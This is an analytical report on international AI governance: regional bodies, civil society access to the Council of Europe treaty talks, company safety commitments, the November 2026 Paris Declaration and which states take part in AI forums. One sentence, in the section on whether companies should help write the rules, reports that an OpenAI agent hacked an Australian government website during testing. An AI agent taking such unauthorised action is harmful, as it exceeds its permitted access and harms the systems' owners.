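The AU's most important AI text is its own Continental AI Strategy, which it adopted in July 2024, a year after its development agency published a white paper on regulating and adopting AI. A summit in Kigali in April 2025 and a policy dialogue in Addis Ababa in May produced further statements, according to the ITU's *Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

The strategy is mainly about helping African countries develop the skills, data and computing power to use AI for their own purposes. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) studied 327 documents on AI from the AU, ASEAN, the G20 and APEC, a forum of Pacific economies. It found that the AU puts particular weight on control over African data, to prevent what the AU calls "digital colonialism". The AU also wants training data that represents African cultures, to correct bias in AI systems.

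The AU cannot require its members to carry out the strategy in the way the EU can enforce the AI Act. The AU's founding treaty does allow sanctions against a state that ignores AU decisions and policies, including cutting transport and communications links, but the AU seems very unlikely to impose them on a government for being late with its national AI plan.

The AU can create firmer duties by writing a treaty, but each country then has to ratify it. The AU adopted its convention on cybersecurity and personal data in June 2014. The convention needed 15 ratifications, little more than a quarter of the membership, and did not enter into force until June 2023. An African AI treaty on the same timetable would take effect in the mid-2030s.

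The strategy could still have a large influence. Many African governments are writing their first AI policies, and a ministry with three people working on the subject may be glad of a text to adapt. The strategy also gives AU diplomats a position that African governments have already agreed on, which they can present in forums such as the G20 without consulting 55 governments on each sentence.

### What the AU's G20 seat was worth in 2026

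The United States kept South Africa out of the G20 during the US presidency in 2026, which left the AU as the only full member from Africa. The Stimson Center's *The G20 Fracture* (2026) argued at the start of the year that this would leave the continent without its "primary economic voice", even with the AU present.

This commentary, written before most of the year's meetings, mistakes Poland's invitation for membership. But it is right that the AU could not replace South Africa, which has a finance ministry, a central bank and its own technology regulators. When the G20's innovation ministers promised in September to test AI in public services and train workers, South Africa could have done this in its own hospitals and schools, while the AU has none.

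South Africa could also have argued for whatever its government wanted, whereas the AU has to find a position that members with different interests can accept. Countries with large technology sectors, such as Kenya and Nigeria, may want different things from countries where most people are still offline.

The seat was still worth having. The United States was cutting the number of guests, and as a guest, the AU could have lost its place as quietly as the head of the World Bank did. Permanent membership did not protect South Africa, but excluding the AU would have meant a dispute with the whole continent.

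The seat also gave the AU the right to object. If the AU had opposed the ministers' AI statement, the United States could not have presented the statement as a consensus of everyone present. The AU joined the consensus. The sentence on national sovereignty may have made that easier, since it fits the AU's wish for African control over African data.

As an AU member, South Africa could have passed its views on AI to the AU's delegation. This would have been a poor substitute for its own seat, because 54 other governments had an equal claim on the delegation's time. There is no public sign that the AU made its cooperation on AI conditional on South Africa's return.

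### ASEAN's voluntary guides

ASEAN has less of a presence of its own. G20 hosts have often invited the country chairing ASEAN that year as a guest. Indonesia is a G20 member but represents only itself. ASEAN countries endorsed the AI summit statements individually: Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore at Bletchley and in Seoul, and Cambodia, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand in Paris.

ASEAN has worked on AI mostly within its own region. It published a guide on AI governance and ethics in February 2024 and expanded it in January 2025 to cover generative AI, which produces text and images. The guide recommends voluntary steps for organisations that design or use AI, such as deciding how closely people should supervise a system and telling users when they are dealing with one.

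Turobov and colleagues write that ASEAN "mandates" fairness safeguards, but "recommends" would be closer, since elsewhere they describe its approach as one of voluntary standards.

ASEAN decides by consultation and consensus. Suppose ten of its members wanted to require companies to report serious AI accidents, and one objected. The ten could drop the idea, carry it out separately or change "must" to "should". The last option lets every member agree to the text, which helps explain why ASEAN's texts on AI are so often guides.

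ASEAN's members also have different partners. At least seven of the 11 have signed the agreement for the Chinese-led organisation in Shanghai. Singapore had not signed by the end of July 2026, and it is the only ASEAN country in either the Global Partnership on AI or the testing network. The members would probably not agree on, say, whether Chinese or Western testing methods should become the standard.

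ASEAN decides by consensus, but its members can still agree on some common positions. Its leaders issued a joint statement on AI with the United States in 2024, and they also work with China and India. Turobov and colleagues see this as a deliberate strategy to stop any one power from dominating the region. It probably is, but it also limits ASEAN to statements that won't offend members friendly with any of those powers.

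### Whether binding rules matter so much

Comparing regional bodies by their power to make binding rules is arguably a European habit. Turobov and colleagues argue that what rules do matters more than their legal form. The four bodies they studied shared ten priorities, including education, work and gender equality, but pursued them with different tools. They point out that 117 million people in ASEAN work in the informal economy, outside registered companies. A law written for large corporations would miss most of these workers, but training might reach more of them.

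That seems right for many of the problems these bodies face. If a clinic in rural Laos misuses an AI system because nobody there understands it, a fine won't help much. But the study analyzes official documents. These can show what governments said they wanted but not whether anything changed, and two bodies that both promise to reduce bias can get very different results.

The argument is also weaker for the companies that build the most capable models. They have the lawyers and engineers to follow whatever rules they must, but they may not do something costly when no one can make them. The EU's power to legislate therefore gives it an advantage that training programmes cannot replace.

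### The Gulf states

The Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC) consists of Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In October 2023 it produced an ethical framework for prosecutors who use AI. Its standards organisation adopted international technical standards for AI in January 2024, and a working group on AI and emerging technology followed in October, according to the ITU.

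Adopting a standard that others wrote is a modest but useful step, because if all six countries accept the same one, a supplier can design a product once for the whole region. The standards are voluntary unless governments make them compulsory.

In the wider forums, the Gulf states act separately. Saudi Arabia is in the G20 and the Global Partnership on AI, Oman has signed up to the Shanghai organisation, and the United Arab Emirates is due to host the 2028 summit. The Digital Cooperation Organization, based in Riyadh, has published more on AI than the GCC, but its members include Nigeria and Pakistan, so it isn't really a regional body.

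Latin America has no regional seat, though its governments issued declarations on AI in Santiago, Cartagena and Montevideo between October 2023 and October 2024. None of these meetings created an organisation that could take a Latin American position to the G20 or sign a treaty.

### Status and power compared

| Body | Forum | Status | Can it bind its members there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | G7 and G20 | Full member, but does not host | Not by the group's texts, though it can pass laws to carry them out |
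| EU | Global Partnership on AI | Listed as a member, under an OECD protocol that gives no vote | No |
| EU | Testing network | Full member | No, the network makes no binding rules |
| EU | UN General Assembly | Observer with extra speaking rights | No, each country votes for itself |
| EU | AI summits | Endorsed all five main texts | No, the texts are voluntary |
| EU | Council of Europe AI convention | Has ratified, and will be a party once it is in force | Yes, all 27 |
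| African Union | G20 | Full member since 2023 | No |
| African Union | UN General Assembly | Observer | No |
| African Union | AI summits | Its Commission endorsed the Paris statement | No |
| ASEAN | G20 | No seat, though its chair is often a guest | No |
| ASEAN | UN General Assembly | Observer | No |
| ASEAN | AI summits | Did not endorse the Bletchley, Seoul or Paris texts | No |
| GCC | Its own standards organisation | Forum for its members | Only if governments make a standard compulsory |

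## Companies and civil society: present, consulted and sometimes signing

Companies, campaign groups and universities, unlike regional bodies, do not act for governments, and they have no vote in any of the main AI forums. They take part in four other ways.

| Kind of place | Case | What the holder could do | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accredited observer | AlgorithmWatch, a digital rights group, at the Council of Europe's treaty talks | Attend the plenary, speak and propose wording | Enter the drafting group or vote |
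| Invited speaker | The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Hugging Face at the UN Security Council | Address the members at one meeting | Table a resolution, vote or come back uninvited |
| Seat on an advisory council | Business and civil society groups in the Global Partnership on AI | Speak to ministers and propose projects | Take part in the decisions |
| Co-signatory | Nine companies in Paris in November 2026 | Make promises in the same text as governments | Bind anyone but themselves |

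A co-signatory in this sense signs a non-binding declaration, not a treaty.

Companies and civil society groups are usually more closely involved in drafting when the text has less legal force. The Council of Europe admitted them to meetings while it was studying the idea of a treaty, but excluded them when governments began to write one.

### The closed drafting group in Strasbourg

For two years, civil society observers took part in all the meetings of CAHAI, the committee that did the preparatory work for the convention. Its successor, the CAI, admitted them to the plenary but not to the drafting group it set up in September 2022 for potential parties to the convention.

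Six observers wrote to the chair, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, to object. They were AlgorithmWatch, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), the conference of international NGOs (CINGO), Fair Trials, Homo Digitalis and the Istanbul Bar Association. They asked to join the drafting group or, failing that, to watch it without speaking. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) records that they repeated the request to watch at the plenary in January 2023, and that four member states supported closer observation.

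Schneider replied that the committee had already decided the matter, though its voting members could revise the decision. Outsiders had contributed to CAHAI's work and commented on the first draft. He said that the Council of Europe involved them in writing treaties, but that not every discussion was open to everyone.

He proposed instead that the plenary meet before and after each drafting session. Within a few days of a session, everyone in the plenary would receive the new text with reasons for the changes, and could comment or suggest wording. The committee endorsed this procedure and kept the drafting group closed.

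Observers could therefore propose wording, but they could not hear which government objected to it. If a group asked for a right to human review and the next draft left it out, the group would receive an explanation, but too late to offer a friendly delegation a compromise to put forward.

The official report defends the arrangement as established practice among governments. Statewatch cites a Euractiv report that the United States wanted confidentiality. De Capitani's *The CoE Convention on AI* says Euractiv also reported that the American delegation had opposed publishing the first draft. Confidentiality can be useful because negotiators may find it harder to make concessions that will be in the news the next day. But the committee could have let observers watch on condition that they did not reveal who said what.

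Biometric Update's *NGOs critical of biometrics technology excluded from process* reported that the groups would not see the final text before the plenary adopted it. Schneider's procedure allowed them to see it first, but only if there was enough time. Before the last plenary, in March 2024, De Capitani expected observers to have less than 24 hours to read the revised convention and comment.

The protests continued throughout the negotiations. In Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023), three campaigners argued that the Council of Europe should have followed the precedent of its recently updated data protection convention, which civil society helped to shape, instead of its 2001 cybercrime convention. They wrongly linked the secrecy of the cybercrime talks to the attacks of 11 September 2001, since governments had largely finished that text by then.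 Their comparison is still useful because the updated data protection convention is also a treaty, so governments can evidently write binding rules with campaigners present.

AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society observers call for an effective Council of Europe Convention* introduced a joint statement that seven organisations issued on 28 January 2023. The organisations asked the drafters to treat CAHAI's final report as a baseline and build on it. That July, civil society groups complained that governments had excluded them from the drafting group's formal and informal meetings. They pointed out that the committee's own mandate included strengthening their "meaningful participation", but the drafting group stayed closed to them. Müller's *Battle in Strasbourg* lists eleven organisations that urged governments to stand up to company lobbying.

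Companies were formally no better off, but American companies could lobby a delegation that was in the drafting group and already leaned towards their position. In January 2024 SIIA, an American software industry association, published a letter urging Secretary of State Antony Blinken to oppose "binding standards for private industry" in the treaty (SIIA 2024). The United States had taken roughly that position months earlier, so the letter did not cause it, but may have made the position harder to abandon.

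Campaigners lobbied governments too. More than 90 organisations and academics backed an open letter asking for equal coverage of the public and private sectors, according to CAIDP. The European Commission wanted something similar. But only governments that sided with the companies were reported to have threatened not to sign.

### Seats beside ministers

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) involves outsiders much earlier. Business, trade unions, civil society and technical groups have a place at every level, including the ministers' Council. Under the governance rules in GPAI (2024), anyone in the Steering Group may add an item to its agenda, including a new project. The group, which was to meet about once a month, takes no decisions itself.

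A consumer organisation with a seat there could, for instance, propose a study of AI systems that set insurance prices. It could argue for the study over several meetings, help shape the proposal, and make its case again when the Plenary considered it. AlgorithmWatch had no such opportunity in Strasbourg. Any member government could still stop the study, because the Plenary decides by consensus among them.

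Governments risk little by being this open, since a government that loses an argument ends up with a non-binding report it dislikes.

### Speaking at the United Nations

At the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, companies and campaigners could speak, and their representatives co-chaired the thematic discussions with governments.

Before the UN settled the rules, the civil society groups ECNL and Global Partners Digital proposed an advisory council in their *Consultation on the AI Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue*. The council would have included a civil society member and helped set the agenda. The General Assembly instead left the choice of main topics to two ambassadors.

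The two groups also asked the UN not to count industry associations, or think tanks funded mostly by industry, as civil society. Otherwise, a body funded by AI companies could take a speaking slot meant for public-interest groups. The resolution refers to "all relevant stakeholders" without making this distinction.

They came closer to getting what they wanted on the UN's Scientific Panel. They had asked for declarations of interests and a co-chair from civil society or academia. Panel members must now disclose their financial interests, and one co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, is an academic.

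Heads of AI companies addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, when France convened a meeting on AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke in New York, while Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, joined by video.

Amodei said that badly managed AI could endanger humanity, and Altman said that "we could lose control of the future to AI", according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Both wanted governments to agree on safeguards and to prevent any one company or country from holding too much of the technology's power. Amodei specifically asked governments to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing, misuse and loss of control.

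The governments replied with familiar positions. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the companies were right and promised to put the subject at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the task to regulating atomic energy. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected any "new global governance structure". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against exclusive technology clubs and promoted open-source models.

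Amodei and Altman could not turn their requests into a draft resolution or vote on one. The United States and China can each veto Security Council resolutions, so even a sympathetic government would have struggled to get one adopted for them.

France had already invited AI executives to a working lunch with the G7 leaders at Evian in June, a step that Tanner and colleagues call unprecedented. The guests came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Salesforce, among others. Regulation and AI infrastructure were on the agenda. Both invitations depended on France wanting the companies there, and another host could choose differently.

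### What companies promised in Seoul

Companies had been making promises at intergovernmental meetings for some time. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies adopted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to TVC News, they included Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with companies from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. The framework had to define the level of risk the company would consider intolerable. If the company could not keep a model's risks below that level, it was not to develop or release the model.

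Companies have kept their voluntary promise to publish frameworks better than one might expect, though not every signatory met the Paris deadline. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had frameworks before the summit opened. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs shortly before the deadline.

It is much harder to tell whether companies have followed their frameworks. Each company chose its own thresholds, tests its own models against them and can rewrite the framework later, and the commitments did not create an inspector. A company that has never held back a model may have managed the risks well or set its threshold too high, and outsiders often can't tell which.

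Governments were supposed to help with this by working out shared thresholds in time for the Paris summit, but they did not. Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity". The Deccan Herald opinion column *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough* contrasted the companies' specific commitments at the first two summits with the "hazy goals" of the Paris statement. That is a fair contrast in wording, but specific commitments are only worth more than vague ones if somebody can check whether they are kept.

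### The Paris Declaration of November 2026

France tried again on 9 November 2026. President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, some at the Élysée Palace and others by video. The result was a declaration on the safety and security of advanced AI, which the French presidency calls the Paris Call. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists these signatories:

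- **Governments:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.
- **Companies:** Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Black Forest Labs and Domyn.

Other lists differ from the Dutch one. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists only six governments, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It includes a tenth company, Sakana AI of Tokyo, which the Dutch list omits without explanation. It also names four civil society signatories that the Dutch list leaves out: Bengio's organisation LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French think tank Ifri. The declaration was still open to new endorsements, so these lists may not be final.

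Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign the Paris Call, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. Amazon, xAI and the Chinese developers are not on the lists of signatories either. Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI had joined the smaller meeting on testing at Bletchley in 2023, so fewer of the leading American developers signed the Paris text than took part in that meeting.

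American companies could also make commitments at home, without involving any foreign government. In late September, leading AI companies signed a "moral" accord at the White House to police themselves, Euronews reported in *Les géants de l'IA signent à la Maison-Blanche un accord "moral" d'autocontrôle* (2026).

The Paris Declaration gives governments and companies some promises in common and some of their own. Its verbs vary a good deal in strength.

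| Who | Commits to | Only recognises or agrees to explore |
|---|---|---|
| Governments and companies together | A common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks; publishing non-sensitive test results in a standard format; complying with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | Better reporting of serious incidents, and whether a new mechanism for this would help |
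| Governments | Secure and confidential channels for whistleblowers | The need for laws that make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage |
| Developers of frontier models | Disclosing what their models can do, their limits and their known risks; supporting independent evaluation "where appropriate"; having ways to shut down models under their control | The danger of people removing a model's safeguards; the need for constant risk management and protection for internal researchers |

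The shutdown promise is the most concrete. It covers models in training and in internal use, whereas many rules apply only once a product is on sale. It does not cover copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded, since the developer no longer controls those.

The declaration does not specify when a company should use the switch. It sets no shared risk limits, and the French safety group CeSIA said it lacks teeth. In this respect it requires less of companies than the Seoul commitments, under which they had to name a level of risk at which they would stop.

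The promise to comply with national standards requires nothing of a company in a country whose authorities have set no standards for frontier models. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are American, and the US government did not sign.

The published copies also differ by one word. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch copy include "verification" among the areas that need quick results, but the Canadian copy does not. Either someone added it late or Canada posted an older draft. Either way, the declaration contains no verification procedure.

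### Whether companies should help write the rules

Companies have a good claim to take part because they have the models and know the most about them. In September 2026 OpenAI revealed that one of its agents had hacked an Australian government website during testing. A government that wants early warning of such incidents needs the developer's cooperation, at least until it has a law that compels disclosure and the staff to enforce it.

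A company's signature also helps governments that have no power over the company. Norway, for example, cannot regulate how OpenAI trains models in the United States, but it can get OpenAI to promise a shutdown mechanism and complain publicly if the company breaks its word.

The objection is that companies that help write the rules will weaken any they don't want to accept. Some of the Paris wording fits this suspicion. Developers are to support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which a company could read as permission to carry on as before. The liability clause aims to protect people who suffer harm, but also to give AI companies "legal certainty for their economic development".

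Nobody has published the drafts, so it is impossible to tell who wanted these phrases. Governments can weaken a text by themselves, as they did at the Council of Europe when companies were not in the room. Companies also sometimes ask for stronger rules. At the Security Council, Amodei and Altman asked for more international regulation than the American government would accept. They may have been sincere, but the request was also fairly safe because they made it in front of two governments that could veto it.

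A company is the right party to sign a promise about its own conduct, since nobody else can keep it, but it has a much weaker claim to help write the rules on who pays when its model causes a disaster. The Paris Declaration combines promises and liability rules in one text, signed by the same companies. Governments could separate the two by questioning companies in public and then settling liability without them, much as the Strasbourg committee meant to do with its observers. They would have to apply the same rule to lobbying, or companies would make their case to a friendly delegation, as the software association did with Blinken.

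## Which states sit in most forums and which sit in few or none

In 2024 seven countries took part in all of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, and 118 countries took part in none. The figures come from the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of an advisory body of experts. They sampled these initiatives:

- the OECD's AI principles (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
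- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) (2022)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- a G7 ministers' statement (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024)

A country counted as taking part if it had endorsed the text or, for the convention, had joined the drafting. Belonging to the EU or the African Union was not enough, so the EU's endorsement at Bletchley did not count for Estonia.

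The seven members of the G7 were the only countries that took part in all of the initiatives. Another 24 countries took part in three to six, and 44 in only one or two. Of the 118 countries that took part in none, 48 were in Africa, 44 in the UN's Asia-Pacific group and 25 in Latin America and the Caribbean. The remaining country was in Eastern Europe and must have been Belarus.

### How the sample affects the count

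Only G7 countries could have scored seven out of seven, because no other country can join a G7 ministers' statement. Two other countries took part in all six of the other initiatives. They were presumably Australia and Türkiye, the only G20 members outside the G7 that both negotiated the convention and endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. Without the G7 statement, nine countries would have had a perfect score, but the same 118 would still have scored zero.

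The advisory body left out UN texts because it wanted to know how governments take part outside the UN. This excluded UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which all of UNESCO's member states adopted. Including it would have left very few countries at zero. The United States would also have lost its perfect score, because it was then only an observer at UNESCO (Natorski, 2025, *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*).

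The count also excluded purely regional initiatives. If it had included the African Union's AI strategy, no African country would have been at zero, and the number of countries at zero would have fallen from 118 to 70. Excluding such texts is reasonable in a study of forums that span regions. But the count did include the Council of Europe's treaty talks, presumably because 11 outside states took part, and this kept Andorra and Monaco from scoring zero.

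The sample also contains nothing led by China. Natorski reports that around 40 states, mostly developing countries, joined workshops under the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China launched in October 2023. China did not publish the full list of these states, so participation would have been hard to count. Another limit is that endorsing a few pages of principles counts the same as taking part in two years of treaty negotiations.

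The advisory body used its count to argue for a UN panel and dialogue on AI, which the General Assembly later created. It accepted that small groups made sense while governments were still experimenting. But it thought the absences already affected the groups' agendas, which had little on subjects like access to computing power and the use of AI in armed conflict.

### Twelve states in December 2026

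Since that count, India has held a much larger summit, GPAI has merged with the OECD's AI work, and China has founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The table shows the status of twelve states in six forums. The first column is based on the official list from India's Ministry of External Affairs, and the second on the Dutch Treaty Database as of October.

| State | New Delhi declaration | Council of Europe convention | GPAI | Testing network | WAICO | G20 |
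|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Endorsed | Signed | Member | Member | – | Member |
| United Kingdom | Endorsed | Signed | Member | Member | – | Member |
| Brazil | Endorsed | – | Member | – | Signed | Member |
| China | Endorsed | – | – | – | Signed, legislature has approved | Member |
| India | Endorsed | – | Member | – | – | Member |
| Kenya | Endorsed | – | – | Member | Signed | – |
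| Serbia | Endorsed | – | Member | – | Signed | – |
| Singapore | Endorsed | – | Member | Member | – | – |
| South Africa | – | – | – | – | Signed | Member, but kept out in 2026 |
| Mozambique | Endorsed | – | – | – | Signed | – |
| Dominica | – | – | – | – | Signed | – |
| Malawi | – | – | – | – | – | – |

No state is in all six forums. Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States are each in five, all except WAICO. France, Germany and Italy are also in five if one counts those the EU has joined on their behalf. The G7 countries therefore still rank highest, as they did in the UN's count two years earlier.

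China belongs to three forums, none of which lets a group of mostly Western governments decide who can join. Brazil belongs to four because it is also a member of GPAI.

G20 membership does not reliably predict which other columns of the table a state appears in. South Africa is a G20 member but appears in only one other column, while Singapore is not a member and appears in three. South Africa endorsed the Paris summit's statement in 2025, so its absence from the New Delhi list is a little surprising.

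The entries also differ in what they require of a government. Mozambique has endorsed a voluntary declaration and signed a treaty that it still has to ratify. The United States' total of five includes a treaty it may never ratify.

### The 76 countries in none of the six

The list of New Delhi declaration endorsers has grown since February to 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Two other regional bodies, the African Union and ASEAN, have not endorsed it.

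The six forums include 117 of the UN's 193 member states, which leaves 76 in none. That number falls to 75 if one of them is WAICO's 38th signatory, which the Chinese foreign ministry has not named. Sources also differ on which Congo signed the WAICO agreement. ITEdgeNews' *TICON Africa backs global AI cooperation body* lists the Democratic Republic of the Congo instead of the Republic of the Congo, but the total is the same either way.

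| UN regional group | Members | In none of the seven initiatives, 2024 | In none of the six forums, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 34 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 44 | 25 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 15 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 1 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **193** | **118** | **76** |

The two totals cover different forums, so the fall from 118 to 76 does not simply measure progress. The advisory body did not name the original 118 states, but the lists of endorsers and members show fairly clearly who they were. Forty-five of them have since endorsed the New Delhi declaration, signed the WAICO agreement or done both. None has joined GPAI, the testing network or the G20, or signed the Council of Europe convention.

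The countries that were missing in 2024 have therefore joined a non-binding declaration and an organisation open to any state, but not the bodies whose members choose who else can join.

The 76 countries in none of the six forums have little in common. They include Chad and Malawi, which are among the world's poorest countries, but also Kuwait, Monaco and Qatar, which could afford to send delegations. Nigeria is also among them, although it endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and the later texts from Seoul and Paris. The African Union represents the African countries in the G20, but this only partly makes up for not having their own seats.

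### Why a government may not use its seat

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, was open to every UN member, but at least 30 did not attend, for reasons other than eligibility.

Natorski started from the UN's count of participation and studied who makes the decisions, using public documents, anonymous interviews with officials, and direct observation of UN debates and of summits on military AI, up to mid-2025. The study found that governments control the agenda, the negotiations and the follow-up, while companies and campaigners are mostly just consulted. New initiatives tend to start with a few like-minded governments, which bring in others later.

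At the UN, Natorski attributes uneven participation to differing interests in AI, procedural rules and "different diplomatic capacities". The study doesn't measure these factors, so it can't show how much each one matters. Its voting figures do give a rough idea of how often governments don't use their right to vote, even though voting takes almost no effort.

| General Assembly vote | Date | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote |
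|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 22 December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | 26 |
| Autonomous weapons | 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | 9 |
| Military uses of AI | 24 December 2024 | 159 | 2 | 5 | 27 |

The two votes with the most absences took place just before Christmas. Three votes are too few to prove much, but whether a small mission votes may depend more on whether it has staff at work that day than on its government's views on AI. The February 2026 vote on the UN's Scientific Panel had 72 non-voters, which is much harder to explain by the date. Some governments may have agreed with the majority but not wanted to vote against the United States.

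#### Money and staff

At an assumed €4,000 per trip to Strasbourg, sending one person to all ten plenary meetings on the Council of Europe convention would have cost €40,000. That is twice GPAI's annual fee, and it excludes the drafting sessions in between. A finance ministry could afford that, but a digital ministry with a small travel budget might have to cut other spending. Organisers and donors sometimes pay for delegates, but not for everyone.

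Even when travel is funded, a government may struggle to send someone who understands AI. Its few specialists may also run its data centre and write its national strategy, and that work stops if they spend a week in Geneva. A general diplomat sent in their place can read out a statement but may not be able to judge whether a proposed testing rule would work at home.

The work is also spread across many organisations. In February 2024 a survey of 57 UN bodies received 44 replies, which listed 50 documents on AI governance. According to the United Nations report, each agency deals with a different part of a government; UNESCO, for instance, deals with the education ministry, and the International Labour Organization with the labour ministry. A large country can appoint someone to keep track of this work, but in a small country two ministries may unknowingly give different answers to the same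 question.

#### Visas and clashing meetings

The UN Dialogue meets in Geneva and New York, and a Malawian official needs a visa for each. If an invitation arrives three weeks before a meeting, the visa may not come in time. Host countries can also refuse accreditation, as the United States did with South Africa's finance minister. Delegates who join by video need no visa or airfare, but they miss the corridor conversations where much of the bargaining takes place.

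Even a well-staffed ministry would have found it hard to cover the AI meetings in the second half of 2026. The UN Dialogue in Geneva and the WAICO signing in Shanghai were less than two weeks apart. The G20 ministers met in North Carolina two days before the experts on autonomous weapons adopted their report in Geneva, and France's meeting on AI safety came a week before the weapons conference. Governments could skip some of these meetings, but one that wanted a say in both military and civilian AI would have had trouble choosing which.

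#### Late drafts

A state can also attend a summit after its text has been largely settled. About 80 countries have sent delegations to the summits on military AI known as REAIM, and more than 2,000 people attended the first one, in The Hague in February 2023. According to a diplomat whom Natorski interviewed, the Netherlands had prepared and negotiated the joint text before the summit began. A government that first read the text in The Hague could endorse it or decline, but had little chance of changing it.

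Short deadlines make this worse. EU governments had less than two days to approve the Paris summit's statement in February 2025, and they managed it because they had officials in Brussels whose job was to read such texts. A government without such officials may sign something it has barely read, or it may miss the deadline and be left off the list of endorsers, just as if it had refused.

#### Signing through an embassy

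A government can join a forum with little effort if it does not have to send anyone. Of the eight countries that signed the WAICO agreement at the end of July 2026, only Brunei and Togo sent ministers. The other six, including Dominica, used the ambassador or acting head of mission they already had in China, according to Fudan University. But Dominica will need someone with time to read the papers once WAICO's Council starts making decisions.

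Some governments may have other priorities. Natorski refers to the "indifference" of many UN members. In Latin America, 17 governments sent representatives to a working group on AI that was open to the region. Argentina, Costa Rica and many Caribbean countries did not, even though they had attended the summit that set it up, so distance is unlikely to explain their absence. A health ministry short of nurses has good reasons not to spend its money on AI diplomacy, although it may later have to use systems built to rules that others agreed.

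### Taiwan

Taiwan has the money and experts to take part in AI governance, and its factories make most of the world's most advanced chips, but it lacks recognition as a state. The People's Republic of China has held China's seat at the UN since 1971, so Taiwan has no vote in the General Assembly and no place of its own at the Global Dialogue. WAICO and the Council of Europe convention are also for states. China could object to Taiwan's admission to the G20.

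The AI summits have no such rule, because each host decides whom to invite. Even so, Taiwan was not among the endorsers in New Delhi, according to The Times of India's *Delhi Declaration*. A host that invited Taiwan as a government would risk China refusing to take part. The testing network could more easily admit Taiwan, since China is not a member and no treaty limits who may join, but its members would still have to accept a dispute with Beijing.

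APEC, the Pacific economic forum, gets round the problem by calling its members "economies" rather than states, so China and Taiwan can both belong. But even a forum that depends on Taiwan's industry may give it a lesser status. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supply chains for chips and AI. Panama and Paraguay have signed its declaration, while Taiwan is an observer.

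## Whether wider participation weakens what is agreed

Bringing in the 76 countries that belong to none of the six forums would make AI governance more representative. But many scholars of international relations would expect agreements with more members to usually require less of each one, because negotiators have to lower the demands until the most reluctant government can accept them.

### Depth, enforcement and numbers

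A long treaty with many obligations may change very little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, therefore measure a treaty's depth by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. If a treaty required governments to make companies run tests that the companies already ran, it would have no depth by this measure.

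Some scholars had found that governments mostly keep their treaties, even when nobody punishes violations. Downs and colleagues replied that this proved little, because governments choose which treaties to make and usually choose ones that require only modest changes. They compared this to a school orchestra that cuts its rehearsals and still makes few mistakes, because it has switched to easier music.

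In their model, two countries with tariffs of 100% can agree to cut them. Each is tempted to cheat, and as the cuts get deeper, the temptation grows faster than the benefits of the treaty, so deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. The only deterrent is the threat that the other country will raise its own tariffs again. With the numbers used in the model, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

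None of the AI summit declarations has any formal enforcement, so this argument predicts shallow texts whether ten governments endorse them or a hundred.

The 1996 article is about enforcement rather than membership. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom took up membership in a 1998 article, claiming that "large multilaterals that start out small will tend to become deeper" than those that start with many members. Gilligan quotes and disputes this claim in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004).

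Gilligan first explains the reasoning with an example of eleven states that pollute the same water, ranked from state 1, which wants the least pollution, to state 11, which wants the most. The states that join vote on a single limit for everyone, and the result is the limit that the middle state prefers. If all eleven join, the middle state is state 6, but if only states 1 to 5 join, it is state 3, which prefers a much stricter limit.

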